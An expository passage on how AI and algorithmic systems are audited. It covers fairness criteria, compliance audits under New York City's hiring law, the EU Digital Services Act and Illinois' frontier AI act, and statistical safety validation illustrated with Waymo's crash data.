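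Tone is harder to audit, because reviewers can disagree about whether "helpful" is faint praise, and no later event will show who is right. An auditor can swap the name, generate many paragraphs for each version and have people or another model grade them without seeing the name. The graders' preferences then become part of the standard. If they reward confident language, for instance, the audit will count modest descriptions as worse even where a recruiter would prefer them.

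### Who should choose the criterion

One could argue that when reasonable criteria conflict, auditors should report the measures and leave the choice to lawmakers. On this view, a verdict of "fair" always favours one standard over another, and nobody elected the auditors to make that moral choice. An auditor with a paying client may also favour a measure that the client passes. Lawmakers answer to voters and can hold every company to the same test.

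The criteria do conflict mathematically, but that doesn't justify every gap between groups. Auditors can calculate how large a gap the conflict makes unavoidable. If Black defendants in Broward County had had the same PPV and FNR as White defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have given them an FPR of 38%, against 23% for White defendants. That accounts for about 15 points of the actual 21-point gap, and the vendor would still have to explain the rest. Many faults, such as a text extractor garbling foreign diplomas, involve no trade-off because they are bad by any of these standards.

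Choosing a standard is partly a moral decision. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the researchers who reviewed the COMPAS dispute in The Washington Post (2016) also saw its central question as ethical. Facts can still narrow the options, and auditors often find those facts. Hasan and colleagues first choose measures based on the client's needs and their own best guess at the likely harms, then reconsider those measures after studying who the system could harm and how. In their example of a hiring program, false negatives shut out qualified people, while false positives become a serious concern when the job is in engineering or medicine.

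*Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026) argues, plausibly, that the audit firm usually picks the measure and comes under pressure from paying clients to pick a flattering one. This is a reason for someone else to set the criterion in advance. It is a weaker reason for auditors to only report results, because a firm that wants to please its client can also leave unflattering measures out of its report.

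Lawmakers have mostly not chosen a standard for audits to apply. Demirchyan's *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) reviewed US federal and state bills that would require companies to test automated systems for discrimination, and found that none clearly defined fairness. Developers could therefore pick a definition that their product satisfied, and critics one that it failed. Demirchyan works for a company in this field, Fairlogic.ai, but the bills' wording supports the finding, since it prohibits "unjustified" differences without explaining what would justify one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) likewise found no consensus on how to perform the audits that regulations require. The COMPAS dispute did not force a choice of standard either. Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited the controversy while upholding the program's use in sentencing, and by the end of 2016 Broward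 County had not changed how it used the scores.

A legislature can also choose badly. New York City's law on hiring tools uses an impact ratio, which compares a tool's selection rates for different groups. Demirchyan shows why such a rule would be wrong elsewhere. Men commit more violent crime than women, so requiring equal risk ratings would be unfair to women. If one group is more prone to a life-threatening disease, requiring equal rates of diagnosis would endanger its members. A general law would need different criteria for different uses, and legislators cannot foresee every use of a language model.

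The weakest premise is that reporting measures is neutral. Somebody must decide which measures to print, which groups to compare and what outcome to check against. Four measures (FPR, FNR, PPV and the share of people flagged) at each of the nine cut-offs on a ten-point score give 36 comparisons for one pair of groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, by Berk, Heidari and colleagues, counts at least six kinds of fairness. In the health-care case, an auditor could have published a long and accurate table of errors in predicting cost without showing that sicker patients were losing out. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* calls this risk "bias laundering": a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, and an audit then gives it authority.

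*Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of community auditors, defends a more active role. Its participants adapted their judgements to each scenario but applied their ideas of fairness consistently, and it concludes that good auditors bring conflicts of values into the open. But two auditors who are each consistent may still disagree with each other, and a company needs to know before the audit which standard it must meet.

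The stronger position is that auditors should not set the standard alone, and should acknowledge the choices they do make. Whoever is answerable for the system's use can name a criterion and give reasons for it before anyone sees the results, much as Amsterdam chose a definition of fairness before piloting a model to screen welfare applications. The auditor then tests the system against that criterion, publishes results on the main rival measures as well, and examines whether the system predicts the right thing. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) proposes something similar for companies, which would have to follow a reporting framework or explain why they had not. Such explanations would let outsiders challenge the choice of measure, but without a legal standard the company would still make that choice.

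## Audits that check compliance with a law

In a compliance audit, a law or published standard sets the criterion before the auditor starts work. This leaves the auditor less room to pick a measure that pleases the client, but a vague or narrow law will produce a vague or narrow audit. The auditee supplies most of the evidence, and the auditor gives a formal opinion on whether the auditee met the criterion. Laws differ on whether the auditor must examine the AI system, the company that runs it, or only the company's documents about both.

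### How a criterion audit works

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out a five-step procedure that its authors call a "criterion audit". They work for BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits and has used the procedure in New York City since 2022.

The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does and how people use it. The auditee then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion, asking for more evidence where there are gaps. The auditor then checks that the documents are true. If the supermarket chain had submitted a table of selection rates for its hiring program, for example, the auditor might watch the chain's staff run the calculation again. After these checks, the auditor publishes a report giving the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee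 may see a draft beforehand, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

Compliance audits borrow much from financial auditing, where a company prepares its own accounts and the auditor checks them for a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. BABL AI's staff divide the work on algorithms the same way in what they call indirect verification, where the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks that work. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. Indirect verification is more efficient for a company with hundreds of algorithms and its own testing team, but it protects less against rubber-stamping.

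Financial auditors choose among four standard types of opinion, including a disclaimer, in which the auditor explains why they cannot give an opinion. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, so "passed" can mean different things in different reports.

The firm derived 14 criteria for audits under New York City's law on hiring tools. Eight concern the statistics that the law requires. For example, the auditee must define a "positive outcome" and justify the choice, since a tool might produce equal rates of interviews but unequal rates of hiring. The other six go beyond the law's explicit requirements. The auditee must have assessed the tool's risks, and must have someone who is accountable for bias and can influence changes to the product. One part of the audit can inform another. For instance, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of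 results, the auditor should ask whether the selection rate takes page position into account.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, they have had to get an independent bias audit of each tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool.

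The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which the city's rules define as one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Under the 80% rule, a guideline that US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not impose this threshold, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although it may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

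For a tool that gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide the effect of a high cut-off. The supermarket chain's program, for example, had a ratio of 0.70 among the applicants it put forward. If 54% of the men and 46% of the women scored above the median, the published ratio would be 0.85, even though the recruiters never look at anyone near the median.

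Employers also have a lot of say over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

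These numbers don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. An employer may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study also drew mainly on companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

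Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. The researchers doubt that almost all the tools in use had so little disparity. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because a single violation that continued all year would cost at most $547,500 in city fines, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

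In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection and found more bad results. Of the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%, so the overall share of low ratios could still be small.

Many of the acceptable ratios were also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 270 of 1,000 women, so the women's ratio is 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 270/1,200, or 22.5%, and their ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 200, the rate would be 39.2% and the ratio 1.31. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found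 that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed little about the employer's own hiring. The rules let employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so an employer may rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some of these a random-number function generated the scores. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so they cannot show whether the real tool favors some groups over others.

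The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

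Local Law 144 requires auditors to examine the AI system, but only one aspect of its output. They do not have to examine how the employer uses the tool or whether high scores are related to job performance.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform or search engine to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it is meeting its duties under the Act. Reddit and Roblox joined this group along with ChatGPT, according to Peers, so all three will need audits.

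*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach conclusions with "a reasonable level of assurance". The phrase comes from accounting, where it means high but not absolute confidence. Under Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to the detailed rules described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), "positive with comments" still means that the company complied. Unless the opinion is simply "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for carrying them out.

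Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* reports that auditors judged 19 services against 178 obligations in the first round of DSA audits, published in late 2024. Every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A year later, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received the only fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December 2025, KPMG found.

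The results are much better when opinions on separate duties are counted. Between the first and second rounds, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), which conducts some of these audits itself. These figures are consistent with the poor overall results because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a service had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion on each, it would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Real failures aren't independent, so this is a rough guide, but it shows why readers can infer very little about how badly a company did from a negative overall opinion alone.

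Researchers have also questioned the positive conclusions. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, compared eight platforms on a rule about influencers' disclosure of paid posts. Its *DSA Audits* reports that the auditors understood the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour, yet found all eight platforms compliant. The Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. An auditor who accepts such a benchmark lets the platform help set the standard it is audited against, which a compliance audit is supposed to prevent.

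*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. An error that an auditor misses can spread into the work of regulators and researchers, who rely on the data that platforms publish about themselves.

The Digital Services Act lets a company drop an auditor whose findings it dislikes, as X's case shows. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other firms and reached unfavourable findings on matters that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO, as Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Accountants call looking for an auditor who is likely to be lenient "opinion shopping". The change of firm doesn't prove that X was doing this, and X still didn't receive a positive overall opinion,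 which only Stripchat and Snapchat did in that round.

Audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act examine the company, largely through its paperwork. Platforms must assess their own systemic risks, and the auditor then judges whether they did so properly. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* found that these assessments added little, if anything, to what companies had already published in their content policies and terms of service. Yet the auditors judged that companies had met, on average, more than 85% of the Act's requirements. A third round of reports was out by 1 December 2026. The documents are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir's outlet built an AI search tool to help people read them, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

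### Illinois and the developers of frontier models

Illinois requires companies that build the most capable AI models to undergo independent compliance audits. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

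The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every "large frontier developer" to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. The term covers a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

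Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the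 state within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the required audit does not cover it directly.

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and explain the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to implement them.

The act does not define "substantially", so auditors have to make a difficult judgement. A developer that published one document two days late has presumably complied in substance. But if a developer ran nine of the ten safety tests it had promised and skipped the one on biological weapons, an auditor who counted tests would find 90% compliance, while one who considered the possible consequences might find a serious failure. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best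 practices, but these are still disputed for AI systems.

Under the act's conflict-of-interest rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the act does not create a licence for auditors.

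The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to test a model. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

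A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in far more. Only the attorney general can sue. Developers are not penalized for receiving a critical audit, although the audit could reveal a violation that carries a penalty.

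The Illinois audit examines a company's conduct, mostly by comparing it with promises the company wrote. Suppose one developer promises to test every month whether its models can help make biological weapons, but misses two months in a year. A competitor promises one test a year and carries it out. The first developer has tested ten times as often, but its auditor may have to report a material deviation, while the competitor's auditor can report full compliance. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

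### The charge of empty compliance

Critics say these audits reward companies for having the right documents and do little to make their systems safer. Each of these laws partly supports that criticism. A New York employer can comply while using a tool with a very low impact ratio, a European platform can set its own benchmark, and an Illinois developer will be able to pass by keeping modest promises.

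An empty audit can also do harm if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One audit firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. BABL AI's staff, who have a commercial interest in the success of such audits, accept much of this criticism. They write in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that almost nothing stops firms from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, and that a firm with stricter independence rules than the law demands puts its business at risk.

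Defenders reply that an authority can punish a company for ignoring a risk only if someone had a duty to look for the risk and record what they found. *Null Compliance* criticizes Local Law 144 but concludes that the law is achieving these first steps, because it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer in its survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This reduces discrimination only if the human recruiters who replace the tools are fairer.

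The experience in New York partly supports the defenders. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because employers had published the audits, and Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios because the law required figures, not just an opinion that the tools were acceptable. However, the records went largely unused for two years while the responsible department missed most of the problems in them. Neither study could establish whether the law had reduced discrimination in hiring.

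Some of the weaknesses would be easy to fix. New York has no central archive of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public repository in a standard format and keep the old versions available. *Null Compliance* proposes that the law should cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. This would make it possible to identify employers that failed to publish a required audit.

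The study also suggests setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. At present, an employer with a poor result may find it safer to hide the audit than to fix the tool. A minimum would attach consequences to the audit, but it would also give employers and auditors a stronger reason to choose data that lets the tool pass. The minimum would work only if someone outside the company could check the data.

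Illinois will face the same difficulty with less public information. Its attorney general can sue a developer for violating the developer's own framework, and a detailed audit report could supply the evidence. But the state receives a copy that the developer has redacted. The act allows redactions only where necessary, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and the developer must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns permit. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so the attorney general could at least ask a court to order its release.

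## Estimating how often a system fails

An AI developer in Illinois could pass its compliance audit and still release a dangerous product. Safety validation tests the product itself. Engineers can measure how often it fails if they can define a failure precisely and count every one. Self-driving cars nearly meet that condition, because a crash is much easier to recognise than a wrongly rejected job applicant or a harmful answer from a language model.

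### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Engineers do much of this work in simulation, since testing an unfinished car on a public road can kill someone. In the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, engineers treat the car's software as a black box and vary the "disturbances", the things in the simulated world that the car does not control. At a crosswalk, these might be a pedestrian's changes of pace and errors in the car's sensors. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, tested a driving program at a crosswalk with a pedestrian and at a T-junction with several vehicles.

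Falsification is the search for a disturbance that makes the system fail. Random guessing wastes most runs, because a competent car rarely crashes. The Stanford AI Lab explains how to treat the search as an optimisation problem. Engineers write a specification, such as never coming within half a metre of a pedestrian, and give each run a robustness score for how close it came to breaking that rule. If one run leaves a gap of three metres and another leaves one metre, the search algorithm tries more disturbances like those in the second. A single crash disproves the claim that the car never fails, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence, because it may have missed the disturbances that cause a crash.

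Falsification can also turn up absurd failures, such as a pedestrian who sprints at the car from behind a van and then doubles back. To find the likeliest failure, engineers include probability in the quantity that the search tries to minimise:

c′(X) = c(X) − λ × p(X)

Here X is a sequence of disturbances, c(X) is the robustness score, p(X) is the probability of that sequence, and λ sets the weight given to probability. The search now favours runs that are both close to failure and plausible.

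Suppose there are only two disturbances, the pedestrian's pace (a) and the sensor error (b). Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the car hits the pedestrian when a + b exceeds 4. Falsification might find a crash at a = 5 and b = 3, a combination that would almost never happen. The most likely failure is just past a = 2 and b = 2, where two fairly ordinary problems coincide. That combination is about 55 times as likely as a pace of 4 with no sensor error. An engineer who tested each disturbance separately, up to three standard deviations, would see no crash.

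The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of every combination that causes a crash, which here is about 1 run in 430. The probability of the most likely failure alone can be too low an estimate, because many less likely failures may add up to more. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings techniques from several fields into one framework for validating autonomous systems.

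### The rule of three

The simplest estimate of a failure rate comes from a clean record. Suppose that n trials are independent and each fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

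p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1 in 100. The supermarket chain wanted no more than one serious failure in 10,000 applications, so it would need about 30,000 applications without one. That would take a year and a half of hiring, and somebody would have to check every score. A program with a higher failure rate than the chain wanted would get through that many applications without a serious failure less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance the program is safe.

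Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's rate was no higher, its cars would have to drive this far without a death:

3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance if no one died. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

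Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would give the same kind of bound. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety with respect to deaths by test-driving before release, and would need other methods.

### Sampling where the failures are

Simulation is one of those methods, but plain random sampling is slow in simulation too. Suppose the car fails when a single disturbance, which follows a standard normal distribution, exceeds 4. The probability of failure, P, is then about 3.2 in 100,000. With N runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of P, is about 1/√(N × P). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 3 million runs, of which only about 100 would be failures.

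Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. Engineers draw the disturbances from a different distribution, g, under which failures are common. They then correct for this by weighting each failure by the ratio of its real probability density, f, to its density under g:

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. In the example, g can be a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half of the runs fail. The weight f(x)/g(x) is then e^(8 − 4x). A failure at x = 4 counts as only 0.00034 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as 0.000006, because disturbances that large are much rarer in reality than under g. The average of the weighted results over all N runs is an unbiased estimate of P. Its relative error is about √(4.5/N), which reaches 10% at roughly 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than sampling from f would need.

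The method can badly underestimate the probability of failure if g rarely samples some of the failures. Suppose the car also fails when the disturbance is below −4, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 in 100,000. A sampler centred on 4 would almost never produce such a value, which is eight standard deviations away. After 450 runs, the engineers would still estimate the probability at about 3.2 in 100,000, with a misleadingly small margin of error. Falsification helps by finding both kinds of failure, so that engineers can sample around each.

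In a real simulator with thousands of disturbances, nobody knows in advance where the failures are. Adaptive methods run a broad first batch of simulations, keep the runs that came closest to failing, move the sampling distribution towards them and repeat. They can still concentrate on one kind of failure and overlook another.

### Waymo's record on the road

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. That project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its safety figures, updated on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Waymo, 2026).

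Waymo makes the comparison itself, using a method its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. It takes its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under the agency's Standing General Order. Its human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

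Crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. A typical crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so US drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it uses the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers too. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

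| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the two counts can be calculated. It shows its own intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rate as exactly known. Chance alone therefore can't explain the gap, although the first row is based on only three crashes.

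The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their rate is about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, where 67 million miles without such a crash give an upper bound of 0.04 against a benchmark of 0.15.

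Waymo's total is also very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that does not settle how often its cars are involved in fatal crashes. Their figure assumes that nobody dies. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it judges that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city driving.

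### Checks and criticisms

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the accounts of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle at a 91% lower rate than human drivers and were hit from behind at a 40% lower rate.

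The reduction in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco results can be right, because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and its study ended in 2024, but a reader who sees only one will get a very different impression of the cars. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) limited its website to the more severe outcomes, saying that these measure safety directly. The less severe outcomes are still available as downloads.

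Differences in reporting complicate both comparisons. IIHS says that people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while companies have strong reasons to report theirs. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. IIHS compared human crashes in police records with the driverless crashes it judged a reasonable person would report, which adds uncertainty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of that test and counted 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, against IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count of driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, IIHS's 68% reduction would fall to about 60%.

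Driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 66% of the human-driven crashes in this comparison and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates. Cars with passengers may also drive at different times and on different routes, which could explain some of that 42%.

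Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's advantage. Jang's figures measure the severity of crashes for several companies combined, so they cannot show how often Waymo's cars crash.

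The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right benchmark for estimating what happens if its cars replace average driving, but not for deciding whether they drive better than a sober professional. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as one benchmark, though Waymo had then driven only about a million driverless miles in the pilot the paper covered. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that addresses this, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance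 claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

A deeper weakness is that the operators supply the data. Companies must report crashes, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports are useful for surveillance but cannot be used to compare risk without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Operators also write the accounts of their own crashes. Data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model Jang used to read the operators' accounts classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

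Even allowing for these objections, Waymo has a substantial safety advantage over human drivers on the city streets where it operates. Its results don't support the broader claim that self-driving cars in general are safer than people.

### When past results stop applying

All of these calculations assume that the future will resemble the trials. Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email to a system safety mailing list, that the RAND argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it will change, whereas a car company changes both.

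**Simulators that differ from roads.** In the importance sampling example, the disturbance had a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 1.1, the true probability of failure is about 14 in 100,000 instead of 3.2. A 10% error in one setting makes the estimate more than four times too low, and extra runs would make it more precise without correcting that error. Simulated pedestrians may also react differently from real ones to a hesitant car. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the test covers only crashes that human drivers had, it can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

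Engineers can check a simulator by replaying real trips in it and comparing the outcomes. They have plenty of ordinary trips to compare but very few serious crashes, so the check is least reliable for serious crashes, whose rate is the most important to estimate.

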